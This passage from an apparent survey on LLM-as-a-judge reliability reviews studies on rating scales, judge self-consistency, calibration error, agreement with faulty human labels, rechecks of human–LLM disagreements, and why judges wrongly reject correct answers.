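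The study mainly compared rating scales. The pooled correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10, and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–10 did best on MT-Bench and 0–100 on sentence similarity. The study used 25 items per benchmark and only graduate students as raters, so it is weak evidence that any one scale is best in general.

More importantly for flagged cases, changing the scale affected how judges scored answers relative to one another. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the same model's scores on the three scales was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 but 0.48 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. If a developer uses a cut-off to convert scores into "correct" and "incorrect", changing the scale could therefore create some flagged cases and remove others, even if the answers and raters stay the same.

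An average can also hide rare failures. If 5% of a chatbot's medical answers show demographic bias, a judge that rates every answer unbiased agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time but finds none of the bias. Kappa reveals the problem because chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

Some LLM judges of medical text match human raters closely. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of clinical records using a rubric already validated for human evaluators. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human evaluators' scores, and the median difference was 0. A judge that works well on summaries of records may still judge health advice poorly, and a developer would need to test it on each criterion separately.

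### When the same judge grades twice

Agreement studies usually record one verdict per answer, but an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt because LLMs normally choose each word partly at random, which is called sampling.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured how well each model agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can compare more than two sets of labels and treat a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point one. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

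| Judge | Self-agreement, factual consistency of summaries | Self-agreement, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When such a judge disagrees with a rater, running the judge again might resolve the disagreement, and this is an easy check to make before asking a person to review the case.

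Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped a little. On factual consistency, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3 and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek.

Developers can also switch sampling off so that the judge gives the same answer to the same input every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts performance, but their evidence is weak. Qwen3 fell from 79.4% to 79.2% and DeepSeek from 69.8% to 69.3%, and neither drop is larger than the normal spread between runs. A safer reading is that switching sampling off hides inconsistency on borderline cases without making the judge more accurate.

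The study has no figures for the leading commercial models. It also has no comparable figures for people, because none of the three datasets records the same person rating the same item twice. We therefore don't know whether raters would give the same rating again, and some flagged cases may come from the rater's inconsistency instead of the judge's.

### How much a stated confidence is worth

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, we sort the judge's verdicts into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and take the average of the gaps, weighted by group size:

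ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Take a judge that has given 100 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points | 0 |

The ECE is 7.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 9 percentage points. Most of it comes from the verdicts at 95% confidence, which a developer would be most tempted to accept without review. A judge that is overconfident about its weakest verdicts and accurate about the rest could also have an ECE of 9 points, but it would do less harm.

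Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the ECE of 14 models on JudgeBench. This benchmark has 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error, so the comparison is with the truth and not with anyone's taste. When the researchers asked each model to state its own confidence, they obtained these results, among others:

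| Judge | Picked the correct answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |

GPT-4o picked the correct answer only half of the time, and if it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 89%. The pairs in JudgeBench are difficult by design, and a judge that sees mostly easy answers would look better calibrated. But disputed answers are likely harder than average, so JudgeBench may resemble flagged cases more closely than ordinary traffic does.

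Tian and colleagues also measured confidence in two other ways. One used the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B". The other ran the judge ten times and counted how many runs supported the majority verdict. GPT-4o did worse on both, with an ECE of 45.1 points on the probabilities and 47.1 on the repeated runs. It must often have given the same wrong verdict in nearly all ten runs. Rerunning a judge can reveal unstable verdicts, but a consistent verdict may still be wrong.

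A judge that is calibrated on one dataset can also be miscalibrated on another. Suppose the judge from the 10,000-answer example reports 89% confidence whenever it rejects an answer. That figure is accurate if half of all answers are correct, but if 95% are correct, only 31% of its rejections are right. A developer who checked the judge's calibration on an older, weaker model would therefore trust its confidence far too much on a stronger one.

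One remedy is to adjust the judge's scores using a sample of human labels. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model of how a judge's ratings differ from people's. It aims for calibration in every rating category, so that when the judge gives a 30% probability that the right rating is 4 out of 5, people choose 4 in 30% of such cases. According to the paper, this is unlikely for an LLM's raw output and more plausible after the correction. But the corrected probability predicts what raters will choose, so if they often endorse a certain kind of false answer, a perfectly corrected judge will predict that they endorse it.

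### Matching experts on research proposals

Some judgments have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring those for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

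When Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preferences with those of others who had not discussed the proposals with them, the preferences matched 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. Agreement reached 68% only among preferences that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps such preferences where the two scores also differ by at least 2 points and limits how often any proposal appears, which leaves 92 pairs. Other researchers matched the label on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

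The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which matched only 48% when it spent little effort on reasoning. Baig and colleagues trace some of the models' errors to the order of the proposals and to an excessive focus on the research question.

The lowest score was about 41%. A model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so this score doesn't necessarily mean that the model prefers bad proposals.

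The 77% estimates how often researchers agree with one another, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. It applies only to pairs where one researcher saw a clear difference. Across the whole set, researchers agreed about half of the time, so we could learn almost nothing about a model from its low agreement with a researcher. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, an average of six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

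*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of preferences. Models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin of error was wide. TasteVal covers different tasks and newer models than TASTE, so the two don't contradict each other. But they show why a judge that disagrees with experts about which ideas are promising could still have good judgment about research.

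Experts can also agree with a judge more often on one question than on another. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which GPT-6 Astra judged 135 papers that AI systems had written on open scientific problems. Scientists agreed with the model about the direction of the research in every case, but they agreed about scientific quality in around two thirds of cases.

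### Agreement with a faulty label

Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, treating the human labels as the truth. This works well if the human labels are right, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they are wrong, the calculation measures the judge's agreement with the annotator instead of its correctness.

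The 10,000-answer example shows how large the difference can be. At a base rate of 0.8, the judge is right about 89% of the answers and the raters about 84%, so the judge is the better of the two. They agree on 6,600 + 1,100 = 7,700 answers, or 77%. If we treated the raters' labels as the truth, we would get:

| | Real value | Value against the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 89% | 77% |
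| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 6,600 / 8,000 = 82.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 85% | 1,100 / 2,000 = 55% |

A second judge that copied the raters would score 100% on all three measures but be right about only 84% of the answers. Anyone choosing between the two judges by agreement would pick the worse one. The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote, even when the majority is wrong. They designed the test for situations where verified labels are unavailable, so they had little choice but to rely on annotators. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and LLMs may seem to agree only because they share biases, and suggest checking the annotators too.

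If we know how often the raters make mistakes, and if their errors are independent of the judge's, we can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the equations. Let x be the share of all answers that are correct and that the judge accepts, and let y be the share that are incorrect and that the judge accepts. In the example, raters accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so:

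judge and rater both accept: 0.9x + 0.4y = 0.66

judge alone accepts: 0.1x + 0.6y = 0.09

The solution is x = 0.72 and y = 0.03. The raters accept 80% of all answers, which, given their error rates, implies a base rate of 0.8. The judge's sensitivity is therefore 0.72 / 0.8 = 90%. It wrongly accepts 0.03 / 0.2 = 15% of incorrect answers, so its true specificity is 85%. The method fails if raters accept correct and incorrect answers equally often.

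The correction is sensitive to the error rates we assume for the raters. If we assumed that raters accept 95% of correct answers when they actually accept 90%, we would estimate the judge's specificity from the same data as 65% instead of 85%. To get the raters' error rates right, someone has to check a sample of answers without relying on the raters or the judge.

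## When disagreements were checked, who was wrong?

Several research teams have taken cases where an LLM's label conflicted with a human's and had someone recheck them. The human label was nearly always wrong in some of these studies and nearly always right in others. Much of this variation comes from how carefully people made the original labels and how strong the LLM was, but some comes from how the researchers did the rechecking.

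### Conflicts with published labels

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked four datasets for testing factual consistency, meaning whether a source supports everything a text claims. They sampled 160 examples from each dataset and had four LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) label each one as consistent or inconsistent, using four wordings of the prompt. They then averaged the probabilities across models and prompts to get one label and a confidence score for each example.

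Two experts examined every example where this verdict differed from the dataset's label. Without seeing either label, they worked separately and then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Type of text | LLMs disagreed with the human label | Human label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
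| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Across all four datasets, the human label was wrong in 84 of 182 disagreements (46%), and the LLMs were wrong slightly more often.

When the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disagreements were human errors. At lower confidence, the experts more often backed the original label. Two of the four models were small even for 2024. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of its disagreements with the same labels would be human errors.

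The figures include disagreements in both directions. In one BEGIN example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The reply was labelled inconsistent in the dataset, but the LLMs gave it a 98% chance of being consistent, and the experts agreed with the LLMs. Here a person had rejected a good answer, the reverse of a flagged case.

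The experts were two of the paper's authors, and they too found the checking difficult. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples before discussion and 93.2% after. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had found a problem that the other missed. An expert working alone would have labeled some of those inconsistent texts consistent.

Nobody rechecked the 458 examples where the LLMs and the dataset agreed. If both were wrong about the same example, the error stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer for the LLMs. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with the corrected labels, but the 83% may be too high.

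### Crowd workers did much worse

Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the same examples, with three workers for each. The researchers rejected poor work and had other workers redo it, but the kappa for agreement among the workers was still only 0.07, barely above chance.

The workers called far too many texts consistent. By majority vote they accepted 75.8%, but only 11% to 53% were consistent according to the original labels, depending on the dataset. Even among texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent under both the original and the corrected labels. If a judge had called one of those texts inconsistent, the workers' unanimous disagreement would have been weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

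The researchers ran a second test on SummEval, where crowd workers and experts had scored the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. They looked at cases where the score from a pair of newer LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, differed from the crowd's median score by more than a point. At every level of confidence, the experts' score was closer to the LLMs' score more often than to the crowd's. The experts had scored the summaries for an earlier project, so they had no stake in the result.

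These workers needed only 50 approved tasks to qualify. SummEval's crowd workers needed 10,000 and agreed with one another much better, so the kappa of 0.07 is a poor guide to crowd workers in general.

### A second assessor for cited answers

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) checked disagreements between GPT-4o and assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is an annual evaluation of search systems, and in this track 45 systems wrote answers with citations. For each sentence, GPT-4o and an assessor separately judged whether the first cited passage supported it fully, partially or not at all.

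On 22 topics, the assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's label and agreed with it 56% of the time. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The researchers then sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in total, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| Label chosen by the new assessor | Original assessor worked from scratch | Original assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
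|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| Same as the original assessor | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Same as neither | 18% | 11% |

In both groups, the new assessor agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. For the disputes where the original assessor had worked from scratch, the kappa of −0.03 means the original label predicted the new one no better than chance. But GPT-4o's label also differed from the new assessor's about half the time, so its higher agreement doesn't make it reliable on disputed sentences.

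Differences in strictness may explain part of the result. In the disputed cases, the original assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the new assessor chose "full support" 50% of the time. The new assessor was the most lenient of the three, and a stricter person might have sided with the original assessors more often. Because only one person rechecked the cases, we can't separate the effect of that person's standards from the original assessors' mistakes.

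The examples give clearer evidence of actual errors. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked the sentence unsupported. They also occasionally marked a sentence fully supported when the passage contained no support, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they relied on what they already knew about the topic. For example, one answer said that Taylor Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after another breakup. The assessor marked this fully supported, GPT-4o marked it unsupported, and the researchers sided with GPT-4o. The sentence may well be true, but the assessor's task was to judge whether the passage supported it.

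GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and it sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage supported only the first part. It also rated sentences as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage. A developer could use these patterns to decide which disagreements to check first. For example, if GPT-4o accepts a sentence that makes two claims, the second claim is worth checking.

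In most of this study's disagreements, GPT-4o gave a higher support rating than the assessor did. The results are therefore more informative about people who reject good citations than about people who endorse bad ones.

### Seeing the judge's verdict changes the rating

Assessors' agreement with GPT-4o was 72% when they could see its label and 56% when they could not. Some of this difference may come from the topics, which differed between the two groups. But anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value one has seen, would also raise agreement, whether or not GPT-4o was right.

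In the remaining disputes, the original assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and chosen a different one. The new assessor still sided with GPT-4o in 52% of these cases and with the original assessors in 37%. We don't know how many of the extra agreements were correct, because the recheck covered only disputes.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a more direct test of persuasion. When a rater's choice between two answers differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

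The paper suggests that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better, but these figures can't establish that. Nobody checked independently whether the changed choices were better, and a well-written argument for the wrong answer might also have changed some minds. The researchers would have needed to show raters some deliberately bad judgments to find out how easily raters could be swayed.

If everyone who was willing to switch also found GPT-4's judgment reasonable, the gap between the two percentages means that in 41% of the disagreements, the rater found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own. Many of these cases probably involved differences in taste, with no error on either side.

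*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, used a similar procedure. Annotators labelled conversations without help, then returned to the ones where they had disagreed with an LLM judge. After seeing the judge's label and reasoning, they considered many of its labels acceptable. The paper warns that this second round is not an independent measure of agreement. The same warning applies to the MT-Bench figures.

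### When people miss an error that the judge finds

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on flagged cases, because its results can be split by the direction of disagreement. In the study, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries for claims that the original article didn't support. The summaries came from two human-labeled datasets, SummEval and QAGS-C.

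Two of the authors then reviewed 141 conflicts, comprising all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. The table shows how often they sided with the LLM or LLMs that contradicted the human label:

| Human label | LLM verdict | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Both LLMs found an error | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Consistent | Only Gemini found an error | 6 of 6 | 20 of 25 |
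| Inconsistent | Both LLMs found no error | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Inconsistent | Only GPT-5 Mini found no error | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |

In 78 flagged cases, including three where only GPT-5 Mini found an error, people had approved a summary that at least one LLM rejected. The reviewers agreed with the rejection in 72 of them (92%). In SummEval, a summary counted as consistent only if all three experts had given it a perfect consistency score, so one careless rating could not have caused an approval there.

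People did much better in the reverse direction. When GPT-5 Mini alone found no error, the reviewers sided with the human label in 18 of 19 cases. Someone who saw only the overall totals might have trusted GPT-5 Mini equally in both directions and made many mistakes.

The difference may arise because an LLM can support a rejection by quoting the unsupported phrase, which a reviewer can quickly compare with the article. When the LLM finds no errors, it has no phrase to quote, so the reviewer has to check every claim in the summary to confirm the verdict.

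The checking procedure probably exaggerates how often the LLMs were right. The reviewers saw the original label, both LLMs' verdicts and their reasons, and they used their own definitions of an unsupported claim. They were strict and also found errors in 35 of the 63 reverse cases. Blind reviewers with a fixed definition might have backed the human labels more often.

### How current judges fare

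*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a blind check of two judges, the cheap, verdict-only JEV and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. From 990 items across three benchmarks, the researchers selected every item where at least one judge contradicted the benchmark's label. A team member reviewed these items without seeing the labels or verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 also reviewed them, and an author settled the cases where the two reviewers disagreed.

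Two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and JudgeBench, produced nearly opposite results. The task in HaluEval is to decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. JudgeBench is the set of difficult answer pairs that Tian and colleagues used.

| Benchmark and judge | Conflicts with the label | Judge was right | Label was right | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
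| HaluEval, JEV | 30 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| JudgeBench, JEV | 75 | 1 | 60 | 14 |

On HaluEval, most of the apparent judge errors were labeling errors. In 23 cases, both judges accepted an answer that the benchmark had labeled unsupported, and the reviewer found that the evidence did support it. The JudgeBench labels were much better, and JEV was wrong in 80% of the cases where it disagreed with them.

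The JudgeBench row for GPT-6 is an example of a good judge paired with good labels. Few conflicts remained, and 17 of the 24 items couldn't be classed as judge errors or label errors, because both responses were acceptable, neither was, or the reviewer couldn't decide.

These labels come from a benchmark, not from chatbot users. The useful comparison is between the two judges, because both were compared with the same labels and the same reviewer checked their disagreements. On difficult questions, a developer who replaced GPT-6 with JEV to save money would see three times as many disagreements with the labels, and the label would be right in most of them.

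Which side is wrong can also depend on what is being labeled. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared human and LLM labels on 60 descriptions of workplace tasks. When the question was which permissions an AI agent would need, 20 descriptions had conflicting labels. A review found the human wrong in 10 and the LLM wrong in 8, with 2 ambiguous. When the question was how sensitive the data was, 24 descriptions had conflicting labels, and the LLM was wrong in 17 and the human in 6, with 1 ambiguous. Both questions concerned the same descriptions, so even a small difference in the task can change which side deserves more trust, although with so few conflicts the 10–8 split is no better than a tie.

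Judges can also repeat one mistake many times. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 fields from AI-generated references and disagreed with the LLM judge on 102 of them. Two patterns accounted for 66 of these disagreements. In one, which accounted for 29, the judge treated the identifiers of a preprint and its published version as a mismatch, while the person correctly recognised two versions of the same work. One extra instruction in the judge's prompt might have prevented many of these disagreements.

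### Can other LLMs settle the dispute?

Human reviewers are expensive, so a developer might ask another LLM to decide instead. The TREC study tested this as well. Thakur and colleagues gave the 537 disputes to Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt that GPT-4o had received:

| Kappa between the arbiter and... | GPT-4o | Original assessor |
|---|---|---|
| New human assessor, from-scratch disputes | 0.29 | −0.03 |
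| Llama 3.1, from-scratch disputes | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| New human assessor, disputes after seeing GPT-4o's label | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, disputes after seeing GPT-4o's label | 0.46 | −0.06 |

Both arbiters favoured GPT-4o, but Llama did so much more strongly. Like GPT-4o, Llama chose "partial support" for about half of the disputed sentences, so the two models seem to share a tendency that the human assessor didn't have. A developer who relied on Llama alone would have concluded that the original assessors were much less accurate than the human recheck suggests.

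In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) used LLMs to check three published human evaluations of AI-written text. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation, with one repeat matching the original and the other contradicting it. Huidrom and Belz had 12 combinations of LLMs do the same ratings. The LLM results mostly agreed with one another and supported the original and the matching repeat, and Huidrom and Belz conclude that the matching results are more reliable.

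This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 12 combinations used only eight models, and even different LLMs tend to make the same errors. One of the three evaluations compared only three systems, so few that even a very high correlation can easily arise by chance.

In another study, which rated summaries of meetings, the correlation depended heavily on human-written summaries that the researchers had included for comparison, and which nearly everyone rated highest. One combination of LLMs had a correlation of 0.89 with the original ratings, but this falls to about 0.38 without the human-written summaries. The LLMs could tell human summaries from machine ones but were much less useful for ranking the machine summaries.

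There is still good reason to doubt the contradictory repeat of that evaluation. Its raters gave the human-written summaries an average of only 2.4 out of 5, below two of the automatic systems, whereas the other two groups of raters gave them at least 4.6. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a coding error may have mixed up the scores, but they didn't confirm this. The LLMs were useful here mainly for flagging results that someone should check. The comparison also used average scores for whole systems, so it can't show who was right about a single answer.

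A panel of LLM judges can show which disagreements with human ratings depend on a single judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three cheap models graded 1,000 proofs that experts had already graded. The experts passed 341 of them. The panel rejected 76 of these 341 when a proof needed approval from all three models, but only 30 when it needed approval from two, so 46 were each rejected by just one model.

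In the other 46 flagged cases, two models had agreed with the expert and one had blocked the proof. These are good candidates for judge errors, although the expert and the two models that agreed could all have missed the same gap in the proof. Gemma, one of the models, was known to grade generously, so its agreement with the expert should count for less.

### When everyone agrees

Few of these studies checked the answers that caused no dispute. *JEV-as-a-Judge* included 20 items where both judges agreed with the benchmark's label. The reviewer chose the same label for 18 of them and reached no clear decision on the other two. This is reassuring, but a sample of 20 could easily miss an error rate of 10%.

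In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two LLM judges decided whether AI tutors had been sycophantic, for example by giving in to a student's mistake. The authors reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and 100 randomly chosen replies on which they agreed. The authors changed the verdict on 10 of those 100, and each time both judges had passed a reply that the authors considered sycophantic.

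The paper also labels 520 of the 530 disputed replies as sycophantic, so by its standard the stricter judge was right in 98% of the disputes. As in the news summaries, a judge that found a problem was usually right, and some replies that the judges agreed to approve also had problems.

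## Which correct answers do LLM judges mark wrong?

When an LLM judge marks a correct answer wrong, it has often compared the answer with its own mistaken attempt at the question, an incorrect reference answer, an overly demanding rubric or an outdated fact. The judge may also lack information that the user has. These causes produce different signs, so finding out why a judge wrongly rejected one answer can help a developer find other such errors.

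### Questions the judge can't answer

Suppose a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that wrongly treated $3,000, the cash paid in 2023, as the correct expense would reject the right answer however well it was explained.

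In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used questions like this one to test whether judges can grade answers to problems they can't solve. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that got no clear verdict.

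Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table shows kappa between three of these judges and the human labels.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
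| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o graded only slightly better than chance on questions it had got wrong itself, unless it had a human reference. With human references, even the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 across all questions, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no references and 0.52 with its own answers as references. When the judges had to pick the correct one of two answers instead, Qwen with human references and GPT-4o with its own answers did about equally well.

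The benefit of human references is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The people who labelled the responses had the same references and were instructed to grade as if they were correct, so some of the extra agreement may come from the judge and the labellers relying on the same text.

Kappa also combines both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted answers from their own model more often than answers from other models, especially without a human reference. A judge that can't solve a question may therefore accept a wrong answer that matches its own, and that mistake can't produce a flagged case.

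The dropped responses matter too, because a developer can't remove the hard cases from real traffic. In the labels published with *No Free Labels*, three people judged GPT-4o's explanation of two common types of pension plan. One chose "Correct" and two chose "Not sure".

These results suggest that an easy way to check a flagged case is to have the judge model answer the question without seeing any candidate answers. If its answer is wrong, its rejection of the user's preferred answer deserves little weight.

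### Wrong and incomplete references

A reference answer helps only if it is right, because a judge that trusted a wrong one would reject correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but a sign error in the reference led to an area of 0 and the conclusion that no triangle existed.

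The researchers also edited good references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, they compared how well the five judges agreed with people under different references:

| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was worse than none and mainly caused judges to reject correct answers. Checked GPT-4o references worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so a team may save time by checking model-written references instead of writing its own.

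The researchers saw GPT-4o reject an incorrect reference several times, but they saw no other judge do this. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and a type of retirement account. GPT-4o detected the swap and accepted the correct response, although its prompt said that the reference was always correct.

More often, a reference is true but leaves out other correct answers. The August 2026 paper *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured this on short factual questions from an existing dataset. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references. By the paper's estimate, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

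The paper also introduces FactForm, a grader that first compares an answer with the references. If the references don't show whether the answer is correct, FactForm uses a short note based on Wikipedia. It searches for this evidence using only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence what it finds.

The next table compares FactForm with an LLM judge that had only the references. The last column combines their error rates with the raters and base rate from the 10,000-answer example. FactForm gives scores between 0 and 1, so its rates are approximate.

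| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of flagged cases where the grader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with references only | 19.8% | 2.7% | 65% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% | 44% |

With these raters, FactForm would reduce flagged cases from about 2,200 to 1,330 per 10,000 answers. But the number of wrong answers that both the grader and the raters accept would rise from about 22 to 58. A developer who cares most about dangerous errors might prefer the stricter judge despite the extra reviewing.

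FactForm's advantage also depends on the references being incomplete. The simpler judge was more accurate on answers already marked correct in the dataset. The test covered only short English answers on topics where Wikipedia is useful, so the results may not apply to long answers or specialist subjects.

### More detail than the question needs

If a user asks what year a treaty was signed, "1919" is a complete answer. But the reference answer might be "28 June 1919", and the rubric might require every detail in the reference. A judge that follows this rubric will mark "1919" wrong.

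The judge in the fire-safety study may have made this mistake, since its prompt required answers to be comprehensive as well as true. The FactForm paper provides some further evidence. Earlier versions of its grader judged the same answers twice, and verdicts such as "partial" or "less specific than the reference" were among the least repeatable. A short but correct answer might therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

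The "cannot judge" verdict was also unstable. Depending on the grader, 79–89% of the answers that received it were correct. Letting a judge decline is sensible, but a developer who counts these answers as incorrect will create many false negatives.

FactForm handles the problem by distinguishing the ways an answer can relate to its reference. A more specific answer that agrees with the reference counts as a match. A less specific answer gets 0.85 out of 1 if the Wikipedia note doesn't settle it, so a small difference in detail can't reduce a full score to zero. A simpler remedy is to tell the judge how much detail the question requires.

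### Facts that are newer than the judge

Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last month, and a chatbot with web search gives the new name. A user who has read the news marks the answer correct. A judge without web search may have only the old name in its training data and confidently reject the new one. Running the judge again won't help, and neither will a stronger judge if its training data also ends before the change.

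References also become outdated. In one example from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a judge gave a correct answer 0 because the references were out of date. FactForm, whose note contained the current fact, accepted the answer.

The researchers also tested FactForm without its notes, so it had to rely on the judge model's own knowledge whenever the references didn't settle an answer. Its error rate on correct answers rose from 8.2% to 11.5%. The increase includes errors from every kind of missing knowledge, and we don't know how much of it involved recent events.

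Retrieval can also cause the opposite mistake. If someone asks who ran the company in 2019, the judge may reject the right name because a current web page names someone else. The judge therefore needs to know both today's date and the date the question refers to.

### What the user knows and the judge doesn't

An LLM judge may treat a vegan pasta recipe as needlessly restrictive if it has no information that the user is vegan. In other cases, the user knows the answer works because they have tried it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether users' comments contain information that an LLM judge misses.

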